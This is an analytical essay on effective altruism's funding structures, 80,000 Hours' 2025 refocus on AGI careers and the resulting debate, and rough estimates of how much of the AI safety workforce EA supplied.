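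A student group that introduces people to several causes fits neither budget well. The longtermist team would value it mainly for the people it sent to work on AI or pandemics, and the other programme mainly for those who gave to global health charities or worked for them. Nobody's main job was to fund what CEA later called principles-first EA. A leader at EA NYC suspected that this division between budgets had shaped EA community building more than any other structural decision in the movement. The working group considered a separate programme for EA as a set of principles. Five of its eight members were in favour, two were against and one was neutral.

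### How far organisations follow their funder

The 45 people invited to the 2023 Meta Coordination Forum also received a short anonymous questionnaire, and 23 replied. They rated how much their organisation ended up deferring to Open Philanthropy on its priorities, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (totally), and did the same for CEA. The average was 4.4 for Open Philanthropy and 2.1 for CEA, although many outsiders would expect CEA to lead the movement.

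At least four of the invitees worked at Open Philanthropy and could reasonably have answered 7 about their own employer. Without four such answers, the average would fall to about 3.9, still well above the figure for CEA. Respondents gave impressions of their own organisations, so they may have overlooked deference that had become a habit.

Open Philanthropy did not set out to control student groups. Bergal wrote that the team had no plan to "cover" the field and encouraged others to start projects, including ones that made their own grants. Zabel thought that several strong organisations would make the work more robust and put healthy pressure on one another. The team later handed both its EA and its AI safety groups over to other organisations. A small charity also has good reason to listen to a funder that has studied hundreds of similar projects, and ignoring that advice would not necessarily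 lead to better decisions.

The objection is that a new organisation usually needed the same funder's approval before it could offer an alternative. Bergal and Zabel expected to set a high bar for anyone who wanted to support student groups, and to ask new teams to prove themselves on a small scale first. Senior staff also move between the funder and its grantees. Zach Robinson was Open Philanthropy's chief of staff before he ran CEA, and Howie Lempel ran 80,000 Hours and the British half of Effective Ventures before Open Philanthropy put him in charge of its work on catastrophic risks. Agreement between people who know each other well is weaker evidence that they are right than agreement between people who don't. Bergal acknowledged that her team could be too strict or too lenient in choosing which organisers to support.

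Open Philanthropy depended in turn on funding from Good Ventures, which had decided to concentrate on fewer strategies. The subjects Good Ventures stopped funding included research on whether digital minds could matter morally. MacAskill later put the welfare of AI systems on his list of new work for EA, but people who take up that work need funding from other sources.

A commenter on Rose's post thought the same decision had ended support for Lightcone, which had received $4.5 million from Open Philanthropy in September 2022 and nearly $3 million more in 2023. He believed the two organisations had a long-running conflict, but said he knew none of the people involved. Three invitees to the 2023 forum listed overreliance on Open Philanthropy among the mistakes they feared EA was making.

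### Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, the day QOSHE published *One of the world's most influential philanthropies is changing its name* (2025). It did so partly because journalists had come to meetings thinking it was part of OpenAI, and some potential grantees had confused it with the Open Society Foundations. It also wanted to mark its growing work with other donors. A coefficient multiplies another quantity, which suits an organisation that hopes to make other people's giving go further. Several readers on the EA Forum found the name clunky, though others liked the abbreviation "CoGi".

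As part of the change, Coefficient Giving turned its programmes into funds and split the team's grants between two of them. Grants focused on AI came under Navigating Transformative AI, until recently called Potential Risks from Advanced AI. Grants that cut across several risks, including support for the EA community, came under Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities. Coefficient Giving said that the team kept the same members, structure and work, and that its relationship with EA had not changed. Rose's job title still includes "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building".

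The team already sorted applications in much the same way. In 2021 it had a single call for outreach projects, which Open Philanthropy later replaced with one call for work on risks from transformative AI and another for programmes on EA, biosecurity, forecasting and other subjects. EA work with a global health focus belongs to a third fund, Effective Giving and Careers, so the new structure keeps the old division between the two sides of EA.

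The funds could matter more if new donors arrive, because outside donors can support one fund without supporting the others. Someone worried about AI can now pay for AI safety training without also funding EA groups. Coefficient Giving accepts that donors' choices may move money away from the division it would consider best. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) had presented this search for other donors as a major change of direction, as Good Ventures approached the level of spending its founders wanted. In March 2026, the page for the fund that supports the EA community, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Open Philanthropy*, still listed Good Ventures as its only partner.

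## 80,000 Hours and its move to careers in AI

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours, one of the main grantees of Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team, decided to put most of its new effort into AI.

80,000 Hours is named after the rough number of hours in a career. It publishes a general career guide, profiles of the problems it considers most pressing, and a podcast of long interviews. Its job board lists openings in which staff think someone could do a lot of good, and its advisers talk individually with some of those who apply for help. It also finds candidates for employers, a service it paused in January 2021, when early data suggested that advice achieved more for the money, but has since restarted.

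### How visible the ranking was

80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but its website still had advice on pandemics, nuclear weapons and factory farming. Only about 12 of the 38 episodes on its main podcast feed in 2024 focused on AI, according to a member of the podcast team. Someone who came for career advice could read or listen for hours without learning that the staff ranked AI first.

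Open Philanthropy's 2023 working group on outreach used 80,000 Hours as its example when it discussed whether EA organisations should be more open about their motives. Five of the eight members thought 80,000 Hours should be more explicit about its focus on longtermism and existential risk, two disagreed and one was neutral. Niel Bowerman, the group's member from 80,000 Hours, became the organisation's chief executive in January 2024.

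The two who disagreed were not necessarily defending concealment. In the comments on *Update on cause area focus working group*, one member explained a "probably not" answer by saying that 80,000 Hours was already fairly open, since anyone who looked at its problem profiles could see the ranking. The organisation's web director made the same point and gave reasons for not presenting the site as one for longtermists. Many visitors had never heard the case for working on existential risk, and 80,000 Hours thought it did a lot of good by introducing them to it. Others would never accept longtermism but could still use the advice. Staff might also change the ranking if they learned more, so they did not want to tie the organisation's name to one answer.

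These are good reasons to welcome a broad audience, but not to make visitors look for the ranking. A reader who worked mainly on near-term causes found the site "a bit disingenuous" and suggested putting its main conclusion on the front page. Staff then added wording to the front page, the "about us" page, the introductory essay and the start of the career guide. Critics got much of what they wanted well before 80,000 Hours changed its strategy.

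### The announcement of March 2025

On 20 March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on helping people "work on safely navigating the transition to a world with AGI". It gave three main reasons. Staff thought AI companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most staff would have predicted five years earlier. They believed people could still influence how AGI was developed, because governments had not yet settled the relevant laws and norms. They also thought 80,000 Hours was well placed to help more people have that influence.

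To support the date, they cited forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus, the views of insiders at AI companies, and analyses by two research organisations, Epoch and Convergence Analysis. One reader strongly objected to the Metaculus forecast because an AI system could meet that question's definition of AGI by passing some tests of coding and general knowledge, assembling a complicated model car and imitating a person in conversation. None of this would show that it could do a job lasting days or weeks. Bowerman agreed that the question was a mediocre proxy for AGI, but said he had included it mainly to show how far expectations had moved. The forecast was around 2056 to 2058 in March 2022 and 2030 three years later.

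80,000 Hours set itself four priorities for 2025. The first was to learn more about the risks of advanced AI and how to reduce them, and the second was to explain those risks and what people could do about them through articles, podcasts and videos. The third was to connect people with jobs, partly by expanding its headhunting. The fourth was to work faster, automate more and hire people to produce more content.

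The effect on each service depended on how much it already dealt with AI.

| Service | Before the change | Plan from March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | Covered several problems | Almost no new articles unrelated to AGI; old ones stay online, perhaps less prominently |
| Podcast | About 32% of 2024 episodes focused on AI | About 80% of episodes over the next two years |
| Job board | Listed jobs in several causes, though not equally | Higher bar for jobs unrelated to AI |
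| Individual advice | Already gave priority to people interested in AI | Same priority |

The podcast therefore had to change much more than the advisers did. The 80% figure applied only to podcast episodes, and the plan for new articles was stricter. Some readers mistakenly took the figure to cover everything 80,000 Hours would publish.

Staff also defined relevance broadly, as how much a piece of work would help make AI go better, which could include work on pandemics or nuclear weapons. Conor Barnes of the job board said that jobs in biosecurity, nuclear security and EA community building would still count as relevant. The higher bar would mostly affect global health, animal welfare and climate change. The board would still list good jobs in these areas, especially at organisations that specialist evaluators had already recommended, but its staff would spend less time looking for new ones.

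### What the website version changed

The EA Forum and 80,000 Hours' website now carry different versions of the announcement. The Forum post gives the original date, "by 2030", while *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* on the website says AGI could plausibly arrive "within the next decade". According to a footnote, the website kept the 2030 date through January 2026. Staff still consider that date plausible, but now think AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035. They give neither period a probability above 50%, and do not say whether the combined probability exceeds 50%.

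Longterm Wiki's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, a summary of an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, describes how people came to expect AGI much sooner after OpenAI released its o1 and o3 reasoning models, then pushed their estimates back later in 2025 as the models' limitations became apparent.

Whether AGI arrives a few years sooner or later matters a great deal to a student choosing a career. An undergraduate who starts a PhD in 2026 may not finish in time to use the degree if AGI arrives in 2029, but could finish and then work for several years if it arrives in 2034. The later date weakens the case for hurrying everyone into a job, but it hardly affects the argument that too few people are working on AI safety.

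The website version also uses EA's name less, though it keeps EA's ideas. In the Forum version, 80,000 Hours answers "Yes!" to the question of whether EA values are still important. The corresponding section on the website is about the organisation's own "core values", which it says are deeply informed by the principles of effective altruism. The Forum post recommends "EA-style ideas" for risky jobs such as those at AI companies, while the website recommends "our core ideas". The website also leaves out a paragraph thanking EA for encouraging staff to question their plans. These differences may reflect the audience, since most visitors to the website have probably never used the EA Forum.

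### The loss of a general careers service

Many critics of the change agreed that AI deserved more attention. One reader was excited about the new direction but wanted 80,000 Hours to pursue it under another name, because no newer organisation could quickly match the trust, experience and prominence in search results that 80,000 Hours had built over thirteen years. The co-founder of a French organisation that promotes effective giving said he had discovered EA through 80,000 Hours while looking for a career that did good. He was quite sure he would have skipped a website about AI, though by 2024 AI received the largest share of his donations.

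Arden Koehler, who led the web programme and later wrote the memo arguing that AI safety still needed EA's ideas, answered this objection by saying that a separate website would take time to build and the matter was urgent. She also thought that an organisation committed to finding the most important problems should tell its readers what it had found. She accepted that the audience might shrink, but hoped to attract others, such as older people who would respond to a more urgent message. Chana Messinger, who had recently joined from CEA, was worried about losing newcomers to EA but thought the change was worthwhile overall. Bowerman told another critic that the organisation's purpose was "not to get people into EA" but to help solve the world's most pressing problems. The critic replied that it still brought a great many people into EA.

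At the end of its introductory programme, the student EA group at the University of Chicago always asked participants to sign up for advice from 80,000 Hours. In the comments on 80,000 Hours' announcement, one of the group's organisers said they had already begun to feel uncomfortable presenting the calls as useful for any EA career when they knew the advisers leaned towards AI, and that they would now probably stop asking. A former organiser added that the chance of a call had been a powerful incentive for new members, and that the exercises that came with it were also useful.

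80,000 Hours suggested that groups offer members a choice of advisers and explain what each one might overlook. Another reader thought the change was a big improvement, because an adviser with strong views should admit them. That is true, but admitting them does not help a student who wants help comparing causes before choosing one. Advisers can have their own opinions and still begin with the student's, as many therapists and doctors do. 80,000 Hours had never worked entirely this way, and another commenter thought it was now moving further from it.

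One reader argued that EA needed one careers organisation covering every cause, and that 80,000 Hours was the obvious candidate because of its experience and reputation. Another replied that AI safety needed an excellent careers organisation immediately, and that perhaps only 80,000 Hours could fill that role in time. If both were right, 80,000 Hours should give up whichever job another organisation could take over more easily. By then BlueDot, MATS and Kairos were already recruiting and training people for AI safety, while one critic called the other general careers advisers "minnows" compared with 80,000 Hours. That favours keeping the general service. The argument for the change is that those AI programmes mostly served people who had already decided to apply, whereas 80,000 Hours could reach people still thinking about their careers.

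### Objections to choosing one cause

Some readers questioned the ranking itself. A commenter who worked on AI full-time and was mostly persuaded by longtermism still thought that a central EA organisation should not commit to a single cause. The commenter argued that putting existential risk above global health or animal welfare required longtermism, and possibly a willingness to let very small probabilities of enormous outcomes outweigh everything else. Koehler replied that the risks from AGI were too large to count as very small probabilities, though prioritising them might require some concern for future people. The commenter found this reasonable but disagreed, and thought the remaining doubt justified supporting several causes.

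Others accused 80,000 Hours of announcing that the search for the best cause was over. One defender replied that it had never covered every cause, since it had no advice on opera or cleaning beaches. The defender took cause neutrality to mean being willing to support whichever cause the evidence favours. Koehler later responded to the same charge by saying that people and organisations have always needed an intermediate goal in order to do good. But an organisation that stops researching other causes becomes less likely to notice when one of them deserves to be that goal. 80,000 Hours had said it would do little or no research into careers outside AI, so it would have to rely on others to point out such a cause.

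A smaller group thought 80,000 Hours had not gone far enough. One critic saw no credible way to make AGI safe in the time available, and wanted it to campaign against building AGI. He also blamed it for encouraging young people to join AI companies and change them from within, which he thought had mainly helped the companies look responsible. Much like Habryka of Lightcone, he suspected that recruiting for AI safety could help the companies it was meant to restrain. Koehler thought the new strategy could include working out how a long pause might happen, but doubted that the world would stop developing such a profitable technology. She did not respond to his criticism about jobs at AI companies.

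### Credibility, consultation and a way back

80,000 Hours also risked its reputation. One reader argued that if AI reached a plateau, people might distrust its advice for years. Koehler agreed that its reputation might well suffer, and said that slow progress would probably be bad for its influence but good for the world. She said she would still be glad that staff had said what they believed, provided they had also expressed their uncertainty. Another reader noted that people seldom mention the possibility that 80,000 Hours would gain credibility by being right early.

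80,000 Hours answered the complaint about consultation less fully. A student organiser wrote separately that it had given the community no public warning, although many introductory courses relied on its material and other organisations might need time to fill the gap. Messinger had said that the organisation had been discussing the change for more than a year, and Cody Fenwick, another staff member, had said that it published the strategy partly so that others could assess it and adjust their plans. Neither comment explained why it had not asked outsiders first. Someone who replied to the student also opposed the change but doubted that advance notice would have done much more than soften the shock. Notice would still have given groups time to find other advisers before the next term.

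Staff were more apologetic about the tone. Several readers thought staff had shown little awareness in the announcement that people working on other causes might feel abandoned. Bowerman said he was sorry and wished he had done more to reduce the hurt. Koehler, who had reviewed the text before publication, said she wished she had made it clearer that staff had considered the downsides.

On 30 March, a reader asked 80,000 Hours to state publicly what would make it return to a broader focus. For example, it could promise to do so if investment in AI fell below a certain amount, or if AI systems had not reached a particular benchmark by 2030. 80,000 Hours had already said in its announcement that staff planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, but it had named none. By mid-April, nobody from 80,000 Hours had replied to the proposal.

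80,000 Hours later decided that AGI was likely to take longer than it had thought, and kept its strategy. That may have been sensible, because a few more years would not make the problem less important. But it has not stated how much longer the expected wait would have to be for staff to reconsider. 80,000 Hours still says on its edited website that it is "planning to identify" the signs that would change its mind.

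### What 80,000 Hours has done since

On 1 April 2025, twelve days after the announcement, 80,000 Hours left Effective Ventures and moved into two new British organisations, each with its own board. It also cut spending on online advertisements and sponsored YouTube videos after an internal analysis of their effects.

80,000 Hours began making more of its own videos. Messinger ran the new video programme, whose first long release was a 34-minute film about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progresses very quickly and may escape human control. The film had nearly two million views in its first week and 5.1 million by the time the organisation published its review of 2023 to mid-2025. The new channel gained more than 150,000 subscribers, over three times as many as the organisation's main YouTube channel.

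This is good evidence that a message about AI can reach people who would never attend an EA meeting, which was one of the hopes behind the change. It is much weaker evidence of how many viewers changed careers. One critic complained that the film implied most AI experts accepted the scenario's main assumptions, although 76% of respondents in a 2025 survey thought existing approaches to AI were unlikely to lead to AGI. That result did not rule out AGI by other methods, but a careers adviser should tell viewers when experts disagree about the forecast its advice depends on.

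80,000 Hours kept growing and had 50 main staff, seven of them on the podcast, according to its *Half-year update* for the second half of 2025. Individual advice, the job board and headhunting now form one "career services" team, according to the same update. The organisation used to publish long reviews of its work, but it has published shorter updates since the second half of 2025, according to its *Organisational reviews*. Outsiders therefore have less detail from which to judge its results.

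Its recent output mostly follows the plan. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026) is the kind of article 80,000 Hours had said it needed. It makes the case for AI risk to newcomers and directs them to a collection of AI career resources. The podcast still covers some other topics. Its *2025 Highlight-o-thon* (80,000 Hours, 2025) includes discussions of AI companies and the race with China, but also one about how Britain is governed.

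The organisation's description of itself has also narrowed. In 2025, a supporter described it as helping people use their careers to solve the world's most pressing problems. *80,000 Hours prioritizes AI safety careers to tackle existential risks*, from the news summary service PulseAugur, now describes the organisation's aim as guiding talented people into careers that reduce existential risks from advanced AI, including systems with the wrong goals and the concentration of power in too few hands. The summary is brief, but it agrees with the organisation's own statements since March 2025.

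Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, took a broader approach in *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good*, which Penguin Random House scheduled for late May 2026. This new edition of the general career guide adds two chapters about AI's effects on the job market and why Todd considers AI the most pressing issue. When 80,000 Hours announced its move to AI, it had decided to go ahead with the book because the text was nearly ready and a commercial publisher could reach more people.

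In a podcast interview with Qureshi (2026), recorded that May, Todd described three scenarios, ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and argued that not everyone needs to plan for the earliest date. A senior government official may be able to do a lot now, while a new graduate has little influence and might do better to spend some years building skills. This advice is more useful to a student than a single forecast, and it fits the later dates that 80,000 Hours had adopted by then.

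### Who advises on other causes

CEA did not take over the general careers service. When a reader asked it to set one up, its chief executive, Zachary Robinson, said he wanted such a service to exist, but CEA had other priorities and lacked the staff to run it. He hoped Probably Good, a careers organisation that covers several causes, would do much of the work, and noted that it had just announced it was resuming individual advice. CEA had recently begun running the EA Opportunity Board, which could list some of the jobs 80,000 Hours no longer looked for.

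Barnes proposed a rough division of labour between job boards. 80,000 Hours would focus on existential risk, Probably Good would focus more on global health, and Animal Advocacy Careers would cover animal welfare. People with more work experience can also go to High Impact Professionals, which estimates that it supported more than 50 career changes in 2025, mainly through a training programme.

This works well for people who know what they want to work on. If Nadia had decided on animal welfare, Animal Advocacy Careers would probably serve her better than 80,000 Hours ever did. If she were still undecided, she could ask Probably Good for advice or use the 80,000 Hours career guide. The guide still shows readers how to compare problems for themselves, but it now also includes two chapters on AI.

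## How much of the AI safety workforce came through effective altruism

80,000 Hours, BlueDot, MATS and Kairos can all name people they helped into AI safety, but how much of the field's workforce EA supplied is much harder to estimate. People who argue about this often mean different things. Some are asking how many AI safety workers have ever had contact with EA, others how many say EA influenced their careers or how many would not be in the field without it.

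Suppose Nadia works at an AI safety organisation with two colleagues. She was going to be a software engineer until a friend took her to an EA meeting. One colleague was already applying for AI safety jobs when someone she met at EA Global recommended her for one. The other went to a single EA dinner at university and entered the field years later through his PhD supervisor. EA's share of this workforce is 100% if we count everyone who has had contact with EA. It is 67% if we count only the two who would say EA influenced them, and 33% if we count only Nadia, who would be doing something else without it.

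### How many people work on AI safety

Longterm Wiki reports that the AI safety field grew from about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025. Both figures come from one person's counts, posted on the EA Forum. For 2025 he listed 70 organisations that do technical research and 45 that work on policy, governance or advocacy. He used an AI research tool to help find them, then estimated their staff from their websites. He estimated about 620 people at active technical organisations and 489 at non-technical organisations.

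Readers soon found both undercounts and overcounts. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had about 18 technical staff, while the count included only ten people there. He also pointed out that the count omitted academics who work on safety without using the label, as well as many Chinese groups. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where the count included 25 people, thought only about a quarter of the centre's work was relevant. Apart Research appears twice in the technical list, once with ten people and once with 40. The list has only 85 technical workers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined, which looks low for companies of their size.

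The total of 1,100 is therefore best understood as a rough count of people at organisations known for AI safety. The researcher from the Center for Human-Compatible AI expected the omissions to outweigh the overcounting. If he is right, the missing people are mostly at universities and other places outside the usual networks, and are probably less likely to have come through EA.

The growth rate is less reliable than the total. An increase from 400 to 1,100 in three years is about 40% a year, but Longterm Wiki gives annual growth of only 21–30%. The figures differ because the 2025 count included organisations that the 2022 count had missed. If technical work grew by 21% a year and the rest by 30%, the field had about 570 people in 2022 and roughly doubled by 2025, whereas the published totals suggest it nearly tripled. Policy work seems to have grown faster after 2023, so the true figure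 for 2022 may be somewhat below 570.

### What Open Philanthropy asked in 2020

The most detailed evidence on how people reached the field comes from a survey that Open Philanthropy ran between September and November 2020. Eli Rose, who later led its capacity-building team, wrote up the results. He and Claire Zabel invited 242 people, and 217 (about 90%) replied. The questionnaire probably took about three hours, and each respondent received $200 to keep or give to charity.

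The respondents were not a sample of AI safety workers. Some worked on AI, but others worked on biosecurity or on building the EA community, and many had not settled on a field. Open Philanthropy asked well-connected advisers to recommend people whose careers looked especially valuable and who had come to the advisers' attention since about mid-2017. It also wanted people familiar enough with EA ideas, or close enough to someone in the community, that the questions would not seem strange. Because Open Philanthropy chose people partly for their contact with EA, the survey can't be used to measure how common that contact was.

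The survey is more useful for understanding what influenced respondents. They first brainstormed anything since their teens that had increased their "expected positive impact on the world" relative to people of similar ability and background, then picked the four factors that had mattered most. Rose judged that about 45–50% of the 867 answers were clearly related to EA or neighbouring ideas. The others included a supportive family and an open mind.

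The 50% figure is a share of answers, not people, so it doesn't show how many respondents credited EA. Respondents gave about four answers each, of which about two on average related to EA. The figure would be 50% if every respondent had credited EA in two of four answers, or if only half had credited EA but had done so in all four.

Open Philanthropy's "EA" category was also broad, including longtermism, work on catastrophic risks and parts of the rationality community, which grew up around LessWrong and tries to improve how people reason. Someone who came to AI safety by reading the philosopher Nick Bostrom or the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky therefore counted, even if she had never joined anything with EA in its name. The list also included OpenAI, whose employees tended to credit it with increasing their impact, though few people would describe getting a job there as being recruited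 by EA.

Respondents also rated 34 organisations, writings and meeting places from this wider category. Rose gave one point for "slightly helped", three for "helped" and ten for "helped a lot", with matching negative points for things that had hindered people. Across this and his other measures, 80,000 Hours, CEA and local EA groups were among the strongest influences, along with Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer. Organisations received 60–70% of the credit, written work 20–30%, and groups and discussion sites 10–20%.

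These shares compare parts of the EA world with each other. They add up to 100% whether EA transformed the respondents' careers or barely affected them, so they don't measure EA's overall influence. They do suggest that student recruitment worked unusually well at a few universities. University groups received 65–75% of the credit given to EA groups of all kinds, and the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone received 40–55%.

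The survey also describes an earlier period. According to Open Philanthropy, the median respondent first heard of EA or related ideas in 2015, at age 20. Rose thought most of the influences people reported had affected them between 2015 and 2018, before AI Safety Fundamentals, MATS or any of the student clubs at Georgia Tech, MIT, Harvard and Stanford existed.

### Later surveys of other groups

Open Philanthropy repeated its 2020 survey in 2023, again partly to evaluate its own grants. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* says both editions covered the low hundreds of people who were working on catastrophic risks or fairly likely to do so, including employees of AI companies, staff of the main AI safety organisations and promising people early in their careers.

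80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that when Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in the field, over 60% cited a specific field-building project as one of the most important factors in their choice of path. This figure is closer to what people usually want to know because it is a share of people rather than of answers. But by 2023 a field-building project could easily be a course or club without the EA name. People who credit BlueDot may never have thought of themselves as part of EA, although EA organisers started the course and EA's largest funder paid for it. Whether they came "through EA" depends on whether one cares about the ideas they encountered or about who funded the course.

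The alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed were more recent arrivals. AE Studio has its own alignment research programme. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) covers about 125 people, nearly all of whom responded to a post on LessWrong. About 18% said they were leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation, and most respondents were under 30. The survey mainly asked about personality, values and opinions about research, so it is a better guide to who the researchers were than to how they entered the field.

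About 40% of respondents had been involved in alignment for two years or more, so roughly 60% had arrived since early 2022. If the wider field is at all similar, most of its present members joined after Open Philanthropy's first survey, when it was much easier to discover AI safety without going through EA. The 60% figure may be too high, because recruiting through a LessWrong post probably attracts more junior people than sampling whole organisations would. But the workforce has also grown since 2024, so the true share who joined after 2020 could be even higher.

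Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* asked people in EA how they had first heard of it. Among those who got involved that year, 17.1% said through personal contacts, 16.5% through 80,000 Hours and 15.2% through podcasts. These figures do not show what share of AI safety workers came through each route, because many of these people went into other causes or kept their existing jobs, and the survey could not reach AI safety workers who had nothing to do with EA.

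In early 2021 the charity AI Safety Support surveyed people interested in the field, advertising as widely as it could. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* compares what academics and people in industry wanted, such as reading lists or jobs. Based on when answers arrived, one of the survey's organisers estimated that half of the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. The estimate is rough, but looking for newcomers in that audience would have given a researcher a very different idea of how people enter AI safety than asking Open Philanthropy's advisers.

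The same analysis includes 61 people from AGI Safety Fundamentals. Most planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship after the course, and many intended to keep reading or take a further degree, but only two said they would seek funding. These answers don't show whether EA brought anyone to the course, or whether those who planned to look for a job found one.

The more recent figures mostly come from programmes that track their own alumni, such as MATS's 2025 survey and Kairos's search for past participants. These figures can show that past participants now work in AI safety, but not what fraction of the whole workforce took part, because nobody has surveyed a representative sample of that workforce.

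### Why these surveys probably overstate EA's influence

Advisers could recommend only people they had heard of, so a physicist who moved into interpretability through a university laboratory and knew nobody in EA had almost no chance of an invitation from Open Philanthropy. The 90% response rate doesn't correct for this, because it covers only the people who were invited. Even among those invited, Rose thought that people on the edge of Open Philanthropy's network might have been less likely to reply. AE Studio's sample has a similar weakness, because a researcher who never reads LessWrong would not have seen the post.

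Who asks the question can also affect the answers. The 2020 survey was not anonymous to Open Philanthropy, which funded many of the organisations on the list and could fund the respondents too. Open Philanthropy came first or second when people chose from the list, but 13th or 15th when they named influences without prompting. Rose recommended mostly ignoring its ranking. Some respondents may have been crediting it for projects it had paid for, but flattery is also an obvious possibility.

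Local EA groups ranked first or tied for first when respondents named influences themselves, but fourth or seventh when they were given a list, so prompting does not always favour the listed organisations. Rose looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about a fifth contradicted themselves by naming one organisation, work or meeting place among the most important factors in their lives, then ranking a different one above it after seeing the list. Because the results vary this much with the wording, they can support a claim that EA groups mattered, but not a precise share.

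Recollections can also be unreliable. When Open Philanthropy asked what would have been the best age to hear about EA, the average answer was 16. Rose cautioned that people may want to look like ideal members who would always have been sympathetic, and that they may remember their younger selves as having beliefs closer to their current ones. Similarly, someone who now has many friends in EA could remember an early EA meeting as a turning point even if it mostly confirmed an existing plan.

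People who left are also missing from the survey. Respondents rated their satisfaction with the EA community at about 7.5 out of 10, but anyone who had found it unbearable was unlikely to have been invited. Surveys of people working in AI safety also exclude capable students who were put off the field by a bad EA meeting. Calculating how many people EA added to the workforce would require subtracting those it drove away from those it recruited.

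Adding up the successes that programmes claim is also a mistake, because it can count the same person more than once. If Nadia read 80,000 Hours, joined a student club, took BlueDot's course and then went to MATS, all four can truthfully report that an alumna or reader now works on AI safety, so the total counts her four times. Asking each programme for its counterfactual effect doesn't solve the problem. If she needed all four, each can say that she would not be there without it, and she is still counted four times. If any one would have been enough, removing just one would have changed nothing, so each had an effect of zero, even though she would not be there without at least one of them.

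In a 2020 survey, at least 13 of the 217 respondents had discovered two branches of the EA world independently, such as LessWrong and the charity evaluator GiveWell, before learning that they were connected. The survey had not asked about this, so Rose thought the true number was much higher. These people might well have found EA through one branch if they had missed the other.

Surveys may also undercount people who came through EA. Since FTX collapsed, some people in AI safety have preferred not to mention their EA connections, and they may leave them out of questionnaires too. Others may not know that EA organisers wrote the course they took or that an EA funder paid for their club. These omissions matter most for recent recruits, whom the older surveys missed.

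### A rough calculation

None of the surveys directly measured how many people would be doing something else without EA. Open Philanthropy told respondents in 2020 that it would ask whether another event could have had a similar effect, but none of Rose's four main measures of impact subtracts what would have happened anyway. The comparison with peers in the first question doesn't do this either, since a student may end up doing much more about AI risk than her classmates because she was always more worried about it.

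Multiplying three numbers still gives a rough estimate: the size of the workforce, the share who credit EA, and the probability that someone who credits EA would not otherwise have entered the field.

| Basis | Workers | Share crediting EA | Would not otherwise have entered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous assumptions | 1,100 | 50% | 30% | 165 |
| Cautious assumptions | 1,100 | 30% | 10% | 33 |
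| Closest survey values | 1,100 | 60% | 16% | about 107 |

The shares in the first two rows are assumptions chosen to show the range. The 60% in the last row is the share of respondents who cited a field-building project in Coefficient Giving's survey. The 16% comes from BlueDot's 2022 course, where staff attributed at most 20 of the 123 careers in AI safety to it.

Neither percentage fits well. The 60% includes projects that don't use the EA name and comes from a sample that EA's largest funder chose. The 16% applies to one introductory course and uses BlueDot's rounded-up figure of 20. If the true figure were 11, the result would fall from 107 to 59.

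The 16% figure may also be too low, because BlueDot's staff were judging what would have happened without their course but with everything else still in place. Most of the other people in their count had tentative plans to work on AI safety when they applied, and some of those plans probably came from an EA group or from reading 80,000 Hours. These people would have followed much the same path without the course, but might not have without the EA movement.

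People who credit EA could easily have had a 50% or higher chance of not entering the field if EA had never existed. With the same 60% share, that would mean at least 330 people who would not have entered without it. Even that would leave out workers who have never credited EA but whose jobs depend on its donors, such as someone who answered a policy institute's job advertisement knowing nothing about the movement. Longterm Wiki estimates that Coefficient Giving provided $63.6 million for AI safety in 2024, about half of all the funding it counted, including government money but excluding AI companies' own budgets.

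If EA had not existed, other people would probably have built something in its place. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute dates from 2000 and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute from 2005, so research on the dangers of advanced AI was under way before EA became an organised movement. ChatGPT would also have frightened some people into the field even without recruiters. 80,000 Hours credits part of the field's growth to the rise of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, but doubts that the field would have grown nearly as much without active field-building. That view is reasonable, but it also favours the kind of work 80,000 Hours does.

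Finding AI safety on one's own has also become easier. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports that only 39% of the nearly 100 AI researchers Vael Gates interviewed had heard of AI alignment. Gates's website about the interviews opened in February 2023, so most or all of them must have taken place before or shortly after ChatGPT's release. A machine learning student at that time could finish a degree without learning that the field existed, which made an invitation from an EA group more valuable. Today the same student has probably read about AI risk in a newspaper. The chance that EA made the difference should therefore be higher for people who entered the field in 2018 than for those who entered in 2025, and applying one percentage to all 1,100 hides this.

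The smaller estimates are more relevant to an organiser deciding whether to run another course, because the existence of the whole movement isn't at stake in that decision, while the larger ones are more relevant to a historian asking where the field came from. Arguments about whether EA "built" AI safety often go unresolved because each side has a different one of these questions in mind.

### When one recruit takes another's place

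The calculation assumes that each additional person makes the workforce one person larger. That would be true if organisations hired everyone who was good enough, but many turn away strong applicants. Longterm Wiki describes plenty of aspiring researchers and too few organisations to employ them. If one applicant gets the only job on offer, the person who came second has to find something else.

If half of the people EA added took places that would otherwise have gone to other suitable newcomers to the field, the generous estimate falls from 165 to about 83, the estimate using survey values from 107 to about 54, and the cautious estimate from 33 to about 17. If four in five did, the generous estimate falls to 33. These proportions are also assumptions, because nobody seems to have tracked what the second-choice applicants went on to do.

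Headcount also doesn't measure all of the value. Employers presumably chose Nadia because they expected her to do the job better, so the field's work may have improved slightly even if it gained no extra worker. The rejected applicant might also take another AI safety job or do independent research.

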